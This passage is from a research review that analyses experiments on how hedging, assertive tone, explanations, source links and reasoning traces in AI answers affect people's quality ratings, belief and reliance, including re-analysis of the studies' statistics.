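The paper reports that quality has a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness and 0.53 with perceived complexity. These correlations don't show how much a rating would rise if someone made the same answer more assertive or more complex. Refusals alone would produce some correlation, since they tend to be short, simple, unpersuasive and unhelpful. The two style scores are also correlated with each other, so part of the correlation between complexity and quality may be due to assertiveness, or the reverse.

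For assertiveness, the two groups of raters may have been answering nearly the same question. In all five conditions, the average quality rating was only 0.09 to 0.17 points higher than the average assertiveness rating, although the two ratings were supposed to measure different things. Tone might have determined the quality ratings almost entirely, but it seems more likely that raters asked how persuasive an answer was largely judged how good it was.

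The averages for each instruction are better evidence of causation, because the researchers chose the instructions. Assertive answers scored 0.89 points higher than cautious ones, but nearly all of this difference came from the cautious answers' low score. The assertive instruction raised the quality score by only 0.09 points over the baseline. A difference that small could be chance if individual answers' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which is a guess. Complexity followed the same pattern. Expert language raised the score by 0.11 points, and child-friendly language lowered it by 0.50. That drop is hardly a bias, since adults were rating news summaries written for children.

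Refusals probably explain part of the lower ratings for cautious answers. Those answers scored 0.80 points below the baseline on average, with refusals included, and the cautious instruction produced about 20 percentage points more refusals. In the earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each answer's quality rating from its error marks. A refusal went with a rating 0.95 points lower, a formatting error 0.76 points lower, and irrelevant content 0.60 points lower. By this rough estimate, the extra refusals would lower average quality by about 0.2 points, or by nearly 0.5 if raters also marked every refusal as irrelevant and badly formatted. That leaves between 0.3 and 0.6 points for hesitant tone, shorter answers and weaker content together.

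In the same regression, a factual error went with a quality rating only 0.35 points lower, and an inconsistency with one 0.21 points lower. The difference for a factual error is similar in size to the difference for all the changes that came with caution combined. The regression counted only the errors that crowdworkers marked, and they missed most of the errors that the authors found. The comparison is rough because it combines two experiments with different answers, and because regressions of this type tend to shrink their estimates. Still, training on these ratings would reward a model at least as much for not sounding unsure as for not being wrong.

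### Later experiments with tighter control

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) fixes the main weakness of the 2023 design by changing the tone without rewriting the answer. Each of 800 US crowdworkers judged one case, which consisted of a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning written by GPT-4V, then planted an error in most of the cases by leaving out an important step, making the reasoning contradict itself, or adding a detail that wasn't in the picture.

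Researchers varied the tone by swapping individual words, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions, "likely" in neutral ones and "definitely" in confident ones. They assigned the tones at random, independently of the errors, so the reasoning should on average have been equally flawed in all three. They then asked people whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. People reported one in 50.4% of the hedged cases, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones.

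Confident wording reduced error reports by about 10 percentage points compared with hedged wording (plausible range roughly 1 to 19), a relative drop of about a fifth. In the 2023 experiment, error marks fell by more than two thirds. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but we would expect a smaller drop here if much of the earlier one came from other things the cautious instruction changed.

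These percentages again seem to mix missed errors with false alarms. People reported errors in 39% of the cases with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, an average of 58%. The average over the three tones is only 46%, about what we would get by including the cases without a planted error, where 15.5% of people still reported one. Confident wording may have reduced these false reports too. But Park and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect on missing steps, and those cases all contained a real error, so confident wording probably did cause some people to overlook errors.

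People's opinion of the conclusion influenced their error reports even more than tone did. When sound reasoning reached the verdict that the benchmark counts as correct, 4% reported an error, compared with 27% when equally sound reasoning reached the opposite verdict. This resembles the result for misplaced answers in the earlier experiment, in that people who dislike an answer find fault with parts of it that are fine.

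Tone had no detectable effect on whether people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Agreement was 3.70 out of 7 with hedged wording and 3.78 with confident wording, and trust was 2.56 and 2.70, respectively. Neither measure is a quality rating, and tone may matter less for moral questions, because people already have opinions about them. But if a few confident words could raise a rating by most of a point on a five-point scale, as the 2023 quality ratings might suggest, we'd expect to see some effect here.

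*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) varied the correctness and confidence of answers about gardening, math and medicine, signaling confidence through percentages and labels as well as wording. People rated the correct answers only slightly more accurate than the incorrect ones (3.77 compared with 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation). Yet when people learned which answers were wrong, their trust in those answers fell by 1.42 points. As in the experiments with planted errors, people seem to have missed the errors rather than noticed them and not cared.

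Expressing doubt can help people notice errors if the doubt appears where the AI is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged whether an AI system had picked the puzzle piece its human partner had asked for, without seeing which piece it had placed. With the system's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong choices and couldn't tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt only where they knew the choice was wrong. People then accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

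The researchers also placed the same expressions of doubt where the model's own estimates showed the most uncertainty. Those estimates were barely better than chance at identifying the model's mistakes. People still deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions.

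## Do people prefer a confident false answer to a hedged or uninformative true one?

Expressing doubt can help people catch a model's errors, but training on ratings will teach a model to do so only if raters don't mark it down too heavily. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) provides the most discouraging evidence. Participants were told which of two answers was false, yet about 70% of choices still went to the false answer over an admission of ignorance. This result holds up against the main statistical objection to it. However, it concerns admissions of ignorance, and experiments on hedged answers have had more mixed results.

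### Choosing an answer known to be false

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues ran four experiments with 300 US crowdworkers, using answers from ChatGPT 3.5. Each person made five pairwise choices and could not declare a tie.

Experiment C used questions about events too recent for ChatGPT to know about. One answer admitted this, and the other confidently gave false information. The instructions described the answers this way and asked people to select the one they preferred. Experiment D offered the same choice, but afterwards the rejected answer disappeared and people had to judge whether a sentence in the chosen one was true or false. Anyone who got this wrong had to wait 30 seconds before trying again.

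Experiments A and B tested labeling. Both versions of an answer had the same text, including any false statements, but one version showed true statements in underlined bold type and false ones crossed out in gray. Experiment B also included the follow-up question and the wait.

| Experiment | Options | Follow-up question | People | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unmarked or marked text | No | 74 | 370 | 60.3% unmarked |
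| B | Unmarked or marked text | Yes | 75 | 375 | 51.2% unmarked |
| C | Falsehood or admission of ignorance | No | 71 | 355 | 69.6% falsehood |
| D | Falsehood or admission of ignorance | Yes | 80 | 400 | 68.3% falsehood |

These percentages come from the paper's counts; its text gives 60.1% for A.

The researchers' significance tests treat the five choices by each person as independent, as if 355 people had made one choice each in experiment C. But someone who picks the falsehood once will probably pick it again. If ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person, *n* people making five choices each provide about as much information as

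5*n* / (1 + 4ρ)

independent choices. In the worst case, where everyone gives the same response five times, the 355 choices count as only 71. The 95% range for the share choosing the falsehood is then 59% to 80% in C, and 58% to 78% in D. So most people did prefer the falsehood, at least for these questions. Everyone in an experiment seems to have seen the same five pairs, and other questions might have produced a different split.

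The effect of the follow-up question on labeling is much less certain. The preference for unmarked text fell from 60% in A to 51% in B. The researchers attribute this drop to making people take responsibility for their choice, but they didn't test whether it was statistically significant. The drop wouldn't be significant if the same person's choices had a correlation of only 0.16.

The correlation may well have been higher than that. In D, people with a bachelor's degree chose the admission of ignorance 24% of the time, while everyone else chose it 85% of the time. The researchers report a highly significant link with education. But the second group was only about 11 people, who made 54 choices between them, so a few participants who kept picking the same option could have produced the link.

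The paper's breakdowns also contain some mistakes. The one by gender probably has the labels for C reversed. It lists 247 choices for the admission and 108 for the falsehood, but the abstract, the main text and a later comparison all give the opposite result, and D's split was nearly the same as theirs.

Most people who chose the falsehood in D seem to have known it was false. Those who chose it judged the follow-up sentence correctly 85% of the time, compared with 92% for those who chose the admission and 50% expected from guessing. If everyone who didn't know guessed, and half of them guessed right, then 191 of the 273 choices for the falsehood and 107 of the 127 choices for the admission came from people who knew. Of these informed choices, 64% went to the falsehood, so inattention explains little of the result.

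People seem to have been less attentive in the labeling experiments. In experiment B, those who had chosen the marked text got the follow-up question wrong 26% of the time, even though the formatting on their screens showed the answer. The question had three options, so we'd expect this error rate if nearly four in ten were guessing.

### What the false answer was up against

Participants commented that the unmarked version looked neater, while the marked one was more convenient for checking facts. They also saw both versions side by side, so they already knew which statements were false and could choose the neater page without losing that information. A and B therefore mainly show that people dislike crossed-out text, and neither experiment offered a choice between true and false content.

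In C and D, the true option didn't answer the question. If the choice has no consequences and one response contains nothing useful, it isn't very strange to prefer the other, even knowing it's wrong. The 30-second wait in D gave people little reason to change their minds, because they had already been told in the instructions that the confident answer was false and could use this to answer the follow-up question.

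Participants said they valued accuracy. In C, they gave an average of 4.11 out of 5 to the statement that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information, and 3.17 to the statement that it should provide information even if incorrect. In D, the averages were 4.80 and 1.25. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare the participants to people who believe in healthy food but buy junk food.

The comparison doesn't fit very well, since a false paragraph about a recent event offers no obvious temptation. It seems more likely that people didn't take "prefer" to mean "what ChatGPT ought to do" and instead picked whichever response looked more like an answer. Developers still have a problem, because a click in a feedback window is just as ambiguous and goes into the training data anyway. When the researchers gave ChatGPT 4 the same choices and told it to respond as people with the participants' demographic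 profiles, it chose the admission of ignorance 71% of the time in C and 87% in D. Automatic judges may therefore not share the participants' preference.

We can't tell from any of this how a hedged correct answer would do, because Experiment C changed three things at once: whether the response was true, how confident it sounded and whether it contained an answer at all. A hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was Mendoza" gives the reader something to use. If people knew that the confident alternative was false, fewer than 70% would probably choose it over this. But arena voters aren't told which answer is false, so the confident answer could do better with them than it did in C.

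*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed the labels, so people had to judge the truth for themselves. The experiment showed 599 people a mixture of correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the responses in October 2025. The basic refusal was one sentence saying that the system was unable to answer. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. The ranking from 2024 therefore still held with newer models and without labels.

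Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, made refusals more satisfying when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. Participants in C and D had said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance, but Nahar and colleagues found that refusing some questions didn't lead people to rate a system's other answers as more accurate.

A false answer can also do harm that admitting ignorance wouldn't. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less likely to suspend judgment on hard questions, including in a study of 310 people where all the AI answers were wrong.

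### Real hedges on right and wrong answers

The medical experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, by Kim, Liao and colleagues, used hedges that came with an answer. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could consult any source. Most also saw answers, four right and four wrong, that the researchers had obtained from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023.

One group saw these answers without any expressed doubt. For a second group, half the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", in place of "Yes" or "No". A third group saw impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge and left the rest of each answer unchanged, so the hedging did not indicate which answers were wrong.

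The first-person group was less confident in the AI's answers than the group that saw no doubt (3.66 vs. 3.95 out of 5) and agreed with them less often (74.8% vs. 80.9%). But people in the first-person group gave more accurate answers themselves (72.8% vs. 63.9%). The impersonal group fell in between on all three measures, and its results did not differ from the no-doubt group's by a statistically significant amount on any of them.

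The next table separates hedged from unhedged answers. "Agreed" means that the participant's final answer matched the AI's.

| Group and type of answer | Confidence in AI's answer (1–5) | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Own accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 3.95 | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| First-person group, unhedged | 3.88 | 92.2% | 56.4% | 73.6% |
| First-person group, hedged | 3.44 | 89.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% |
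| Impersonal group, unhedged | 3.95 | 94.8% | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 3.65 | 83.1% | 52.0% | 70.3% |
| No AI | – | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

Because the questions were yes-or-no, people's accuracy equals their rate of agreement with the AI when it was right, and 100% minus that rate when it was wrong. The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the columns don't average out exactly. Kim and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong AI answers.

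### Why less trust can mean better decisions

Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*. A hedge lowers agreement by *a* points when the AI is right and by *b* points when it's wrong. People's accuracy then changes by

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pa*

Both *a* and *b* are losses of trust, but losing trust in a wrong answer improves the decision. In the first-person group, *a* was 3.0 and *b* was 8.4. Half of the AI's answers were right, so the formula gives a gain of 2.7 points. In the impersonal group, *a* was 11.7 and *b* was 15.2, a gain of about 1.8 points.

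Random hedges reduced agreement more with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because doubt made people check, and checking tends to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one. In the first-person group, people reported relying on their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They also reported basing their decision on the AI's answer less often when it was hedged (57% compared with 73%).

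The gain depends heavily on the AI's error rate, which the researchers set at 50%. With the same values of *a* and *b*, first-person doubt stops helping once the AI is right more than 74% of the time, and impersonal doubt once it's right more than 57%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, hedging at random would lower accuracy by about 2 points with first-person doubt and 9 with impersonal doubt. People might react differently to doubt from a better system, but an accurate model probably needs to hedge mainly where it's likely to be wrong.

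Oddly, most of the first-person group's improvement was there even when the AI expressed no doubt. The group got 73.6% of those questions right, about 10 points more than the group that never saw a hedge. Its accuracy was only 2 points higher when the AI did hedge, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps seeing a few hedges made people more careful for the whole session. The groups may also have differed by chance, since they had only 92 and 104 people after the researchers excluded 38% of all responses for poor quality. Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that hedging didn't improve accuracy, which is true when comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the first-person group, but not when comparing the two groups.

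Showing doubt as a number may not work as well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) also gave people eight medical questions with AI answers, four of them wrong, but displayed the model's uncertainty as scores or highlighting. They split 192 participants into four groups, one of which saw no sign of uncertainty. Compared with that group, people who saw a single score for the whole answer were less confident in their own answers, and no version of the display reliably improved accuracy. People who saw uncertain words highlighted even agreed with the AI more. The scores came from the model itself, and such estimates often indicate high confidence when the model is wrong.

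### Three costs of hedging

Hedging can lower an answer's quality rating, people's belief in its claims, or their reliance on it, meaning how many of them act on it. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a rater might give full marks to a weather forecast that admits doubt, believe there is only a 60% chance of rain, and still take an umbrella.

Rankings and training on human choices directly register only the loss in ratings. Less belief and less reliance are also costs only when the answer is right, and they are what a hedge should produce when it's wrong. The experiments measured different combinations:

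| Experiment | Rating or choice | Belief | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Quality rating | – | – |
| Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues | Pairwise choice | – | – |
| Nahar and colleagues, refusals | Satisfaction | – | – |
| Steyvers and colleagues | – | Estimated chance of being correct | – |
| Kim and colleagues | – | Confidence in the AI's answer | Agreement |
| Poelitz and colleagues | – | Rated likelihood of being correct | Acceptance |

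None of these experiments measured both quality ratings and reliance for the same hedged answers. Two of the three experiments on ratings used admissions of ignorance or refusals instead of hedged answers. In the third, by Hosking and colleagues, the cautious answers also differed in length and content. The evidence is therefore weakest for the loss in ratings, which is the loss that matters most for training.

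The medical experiment's closest measure to a rating was how much people wanted to use the system afterwards. This fell from 3.25 out of 5 when the system expressed no doubt to 2.91 when it expressed doubt in the first person, but was 3.36 when the doubt was impersonal. First-person doubt was the version that clearly improved decisions, so a developer who chose wording by how much people wanted to use the system would have removed the more helpful version.

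The evidence on belief is better. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) asked 304 people to rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. A model rewrote each response in hedged, neutral and assertive tones while keeping its content. On average, people moved 10.6 points toward the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an assertive one. They moved away from its position in 22.7% of hedged cases and 17.6% of neutral ones.

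Half the claims were factual, and the AI was always right about those, so hedging made people more reluctant to accept correct information. But the averages also include opinions, so the loss for facts alone could be larger or smaller than 5 points. Assertive wording did no better than neutral wording, which again suggests that hedging hurts an answer more than extra confidence helps it.

An AI system's certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), this confidence was about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI was certain than when it wasn't. Whether the AI's advice was correct changed it by only about 0.14 points.

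### Confident and wrong against hedged and correct

In the medical experiment, people relied more on hedged right answers than on unhedged wrong ones. The first-person group agreed with 89% of the hedged right answers and 56% of the unhedged wrong ones. In the impersonal group, the figures were 83% and 67%.

But some of that lead had nothing to do with the AI. The right and wrong answers belonged to different questions, and people without AI help reached the same conclusion as the AI's right answers 78% of the time and its wrong ones 35% of the time. Compared with those baselines, unhedged wrong answers raised agreement by 21 points in the first-person group and 32 in the impersonal group. Hedged right answers raised it by only 11 and 5 points, though they had less room to raise it. Even so, the confident wrong answers clearly changed many people's minds.

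The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues suggests the opposite. One group of 42 people saw hedges wherever the model's own estimates showed high uncertainty, so some correct moves were hedged and some wrong moves were not. Another group judged the same moves, described in the same way but without hedges.

| | Wrong moves, never hedged | Correct moves, hedged for one group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, group with no hedges | 56% | 87% |
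| Accepted, group with hedges | 62% | 49% |
| Rated likelihood of being correct, no hedges | 61 | 82 |
| Rated likelihood of being correct, with hedges | 67 | 59 |

When no moves were hedged, people accepted the correct moves far more often than the wrong ones. When only the correct moves were hedged, people accepted the wrong ones more often, by 13 percentage points. Most of this reversal came from people accepting the correct moves less often, but they also accepted the wrong moves slightly more often, perhaps because the lack of a hedge now suggested confidence.

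The two experiments' results may differ because people could check answers more easily in the medical one, where they could follow links or search the web. In the puzzle, they couldn't see the board and had little besides the messages to go by, so hedges may have influenced their decisions more. Only 13 correct moves had hedges, though, and the researchers treat the drop in acceptance for those moves as a description of their sample rather than a tested effect.

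## Do longer answers and added explanations win trust when accuracy stays the same?

People trust an answer less when it expresses doubt, and they tend to trust it more when it comes with reasons. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A later experiment found much the same for explanations of factual answers, but links to sources did help people reject wrong answers.

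### Three phrases at three lengths

Steyvers and colleagues tested their three openings ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure") at each of three lengths on 179 people. Of these, 60 judged GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, 60 judged PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and 59 judged GPT-4o mini's answers to trivia questions. Each person saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct.

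The researchers put no limit on the explanation in the long versions and told the model to use as few words as possible in the short ones. The shortest versions had no explanation. This table gives the median number of words.

| | No explanation | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 9 | 34 | 115 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 9 | 24 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 9 | 24 | 95 |

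The opening phrase strongly affected people's estimates in all three groups. Estimates were lowest when it presented the model as unsure, higher when it presented the model as somewhat sure, and highest when it presented the model as sure. With the three groups combined, estimates were also higher with a short explanation than with none, and higher still with a long one.

The paper shows the average estimates only in a chart, but it reports a Bayes factor for each difference, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. It was over 100 for each step in certainty and for adding a short explanation, and 25 for replacing a short explanation with a long one. With 179 people, a Bayes factor of 25 corresponds to an average rise of about a quarter of the standard deviation in people's responses to the extra length. So the effect of a longer explanation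 was probably real but modest. Adding 15 to 25 words of reasons to a bare answer seems to have raised estimates at least as much as adding another 40 to 80 words.

The extra words added information. In the question about the two carts, the long "sure" explanation covered why the carts' kinetic energy and momentum would differ, which the short one left out. Some short versions were worse in other ways. The short "not sure" answer to the same question ended by naming a different option as correct, so readers had a good reason to trust it less. In *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, the first version of this work, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) mention that they also tried two Llama 2 models but found their explanations unsatisfactory. The results therefore apply to models that already explain their answers fairly well.

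### How confidence can rise while discrimination stays the same

To judge whether the extra confidence was justified, the researchers measured discrimination and calibration. Calibration is how closely people's estimates match the share of answers that are correct. To see how the two differ, suppose someone judges ten answers, five of them correct, first with short explanations and then with long ones.

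| | Correct | Estimate with short explanations | Estimate with long explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five answers | 3 of 5 | 60% | 80% |
| Other five answers | 2 of 5 | 40% | 60% |

The calibration error groups answers with similar estimates, takes the difference between the average estimate and the share correct in each group, and averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight. With short explanations it is zero, because 60% of the first five answers and 40% of the others are correct. With long explanations it is

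(5/10) × |0.80 − 0.60| + (5/10) × |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.20

For discrimination, we pair each of the five correct answers with each of the five incorrect ones. In 9 of these 25 pairs the correct answer has the higher estimate, in 12 the estimates are equal, and in 4 the incorrect answer has the higher one. If ties count as half, the score is

(9 + 12/2) / 25 = 0.60

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones. The score stays at 0.60 with the long explanations because they raised every estimate by the same 20 points. This person became more confident and less well calibrated, but no better or worse at telling which answers are right.

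In the experiment, the average discrimination score was 0.57 when people saw no explanation and 0.54 when they saw a long one. The Bayes factor for this difference was 0.23, so the data are about four times more probable if length makes no difference than if it does. Individual scores are noisy because each person judged only about 13 answers of each length. But these scores are averaged over 179 people, so it would be surprising if long explanations improved discrimination by more than about 0.01.

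The formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties. If the researchers calculated the score this way, long explanations could have lowered it slightly just by leading people to give more answers the same high estimate.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Both scores are close to guessing, partly because the researchers assigned the phrases without regard to whether an answer was right. Ordinary explanations, with no instruction about certainty, led to scores of about 0.59 to 0.60 in separate groups of about 40 people. The probabilities that the language models assigned to each possible answer separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with scores of 0.75 to 0.78.

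Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the model's words reflected this probability. They kept only the judgements in which the phrase happened to match the probability: "not sure" when it was low, "somewhat sure" when it was in a middle range, and "sure" when it was high.

| | Model's own probabilities | People, ordinary explanations | People, matching phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
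| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

A few words about certainty, matched to the model's confidence, therefore improved discrimination more than dozens of words of explanation. The gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the boundaries between low, middle and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the discrimination score averaged 0.649 over all the boundaries they tried, which is about 0.06 above the score for ordinary explanations, compared with a gain of 0.105 for the chosen boundaries. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote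 their ordinary explanations to sound more or less certain, gave similar results. Matching the wording to the model's probabilities only works if those probabilities are informative, and they barely were in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues.

The calibration errors for ordinary explanations probably make people look more gullible than they are. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which meant including many hard ones. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large set of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who knew from experience how often such a model is right would have overestimated its accuracy here. This doesn't excuse people's weak discrimination between right and wrong answers, though, since a general belief that the model is good can't help with that.

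Phrases that matched the model's confidence helped people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but didn't make people more accurate when they answered the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but usually didn't know a better one. When they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

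### Explanations and links

A long explanation gives people more to read but no independent way to check it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and source links separately. Some of them had also run the earlier medical experiment with hedged answers. In the new study, 308 US adults answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from a fictional AI system called Theta.

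The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right option was correct and, separately, why the wrong option was correct. They made bare answers by deleting the explanations. They added three links, found by the AI search engine Perplexity, to the answers with sources. Everyone saw one answer of each of the eight kinds: right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links.

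People gave their own answer and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the response offered good justification. In this table, "own accuracy" is the accuracy of people's own answers, averaged over right and wrong AI answers.

| Version | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Own accuracy | Justification, right answers | Justification, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
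| Bare answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, because the wrong option often seemed more plausible. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the pilot participants got right.

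Explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 points and with wrong ones by about 7, averaged over the versions with and without links. The rise for wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 points. Explanations also raised the justification ratings, as expected, since a bare answer has no justification to rate. More worryingly, when the answers had no links, people rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost exactly the same.

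Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When answers had no links, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question after an unexplained wrong answer, but only 28% did after a wrong answer with an explanation. The figures for right answers were almost the same, at 71% and 28%.

In a preliminary study, researchers watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. The participants then tried the same questions again, using follow-up requests such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or for sources. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, although they changed their answer in only 3. Some said they felt more confident because they got more information in general. Other reasons they gave included seeing ChatGPT repeat its answer and checking its sources.

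Links had a different effect from explanations. Averaged over the versions with and without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8. People's own answers were most accurate with links and no explanation, though the difference from the version with both is small enough to be chance. They rated the justification higher when they got both, and that difference is too large to be chance.

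In the main experiment, 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and 20% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were relevant and mostly accurate. They may have looked for something that supported the answer they had just read, or failed to find the relevant passage.

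Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers included evidence against the answer. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at roughly half. People still agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in answers to three questions, so the difference may partly reflect those questions.

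### Reasoning traces and arguments against the answer

Many newer models generate long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Companies may show users the trace, a summary of it, or an explanation written afterward. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared these three with the answer alone and with a two-sided explanation, which argues for and against the answer.

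The researchers used hard math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers and reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow much of the material but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each version was shown to 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement. After each problem, people who had seen an explanation or trace said whether it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

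| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |

People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation, as did people who saw the summary. People who saw the full trace distinguished right answers from wrong ones just as well as those who saw the two-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other versions simply persuaded people to accept more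 answers.

The paper also claims that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by this measure, false trust was highest for the bare answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation and 40.9%, the lowest, for the two-sided explanation. The one-sided explanation led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by more.

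These differences are uncertain, because each percentage of accepted answers comes from only about 100 judgements. The main text reports no significance tests. Compared with a bare answer, the two-sided explanation widened the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers by 15 percentage points. If the judgements are treated as independent, the 95% range for that change runs from 5 points narrower to 34 points wider. Two-sided explanations are promising but need testing in a much larger experiment.

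Comparing the full trace with its summary comes closest to testing length alone, since both present the same reasoning at different lengths. People who saw the full trace accepted 9 percentage points more of the right answers and 3 points more of the wrong ones than those who saw the summary. This fits the finding that length raises confidence, but both differences could easily be due to chance. A summary may also leave out the false starts and corrections in a trace, so the two could differ in more than length.

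Helpfulness ratings would be a poor guide to which version to use. People most often called the one-sided explanation helpful, although two other versions led to slightly more accurate judgements. When people found a full trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They may have called a trace helpful because it had convinced them, whether or not the answer was right.

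These explanations seem to have improved discrimination more than the long ones in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. If the difference isn't due to chance, it may be because the participants had studied the subjects at school and could check some of the steps. The bonus may also have made them read more carefully than people paid a flat fee would.

### Where does the gain stop?

Each added form of support for an answer probably helps less than the one before. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an explanation raised the justification rating by nearly 3 points when the answer had no links, but by only 1.5 when it did. This may be partly because the scale stops at 7, which leaves less room for improvement when an answer already scores well.

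When Hosking and colleagues plotted the quality ratings from their earlier experiment against word count, longer answers got higher ratings up to a point, after which ratings fell as repetition became more common. They don't give the word count where this happened. Repetition seems a more plausible explanation for the drop than length itself, since a reader may accept a long recipe but not one that lists the same step twice.

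But nobody varied the length of these answers, so the curve could have other causes. The shortest answers may include refusals, which people rated badly for reasons unrelated to length. The decline among the longest could partly reflect which models wrote them. Crowdworkers marked repetition in 5.6% of the answers from each of the two Command models but only 0.3% of those from MPT, and both Command models also had lower average ratings than MPT. These models are from 2023, and newer ones may be able to write much longer answers before repeating themselves.

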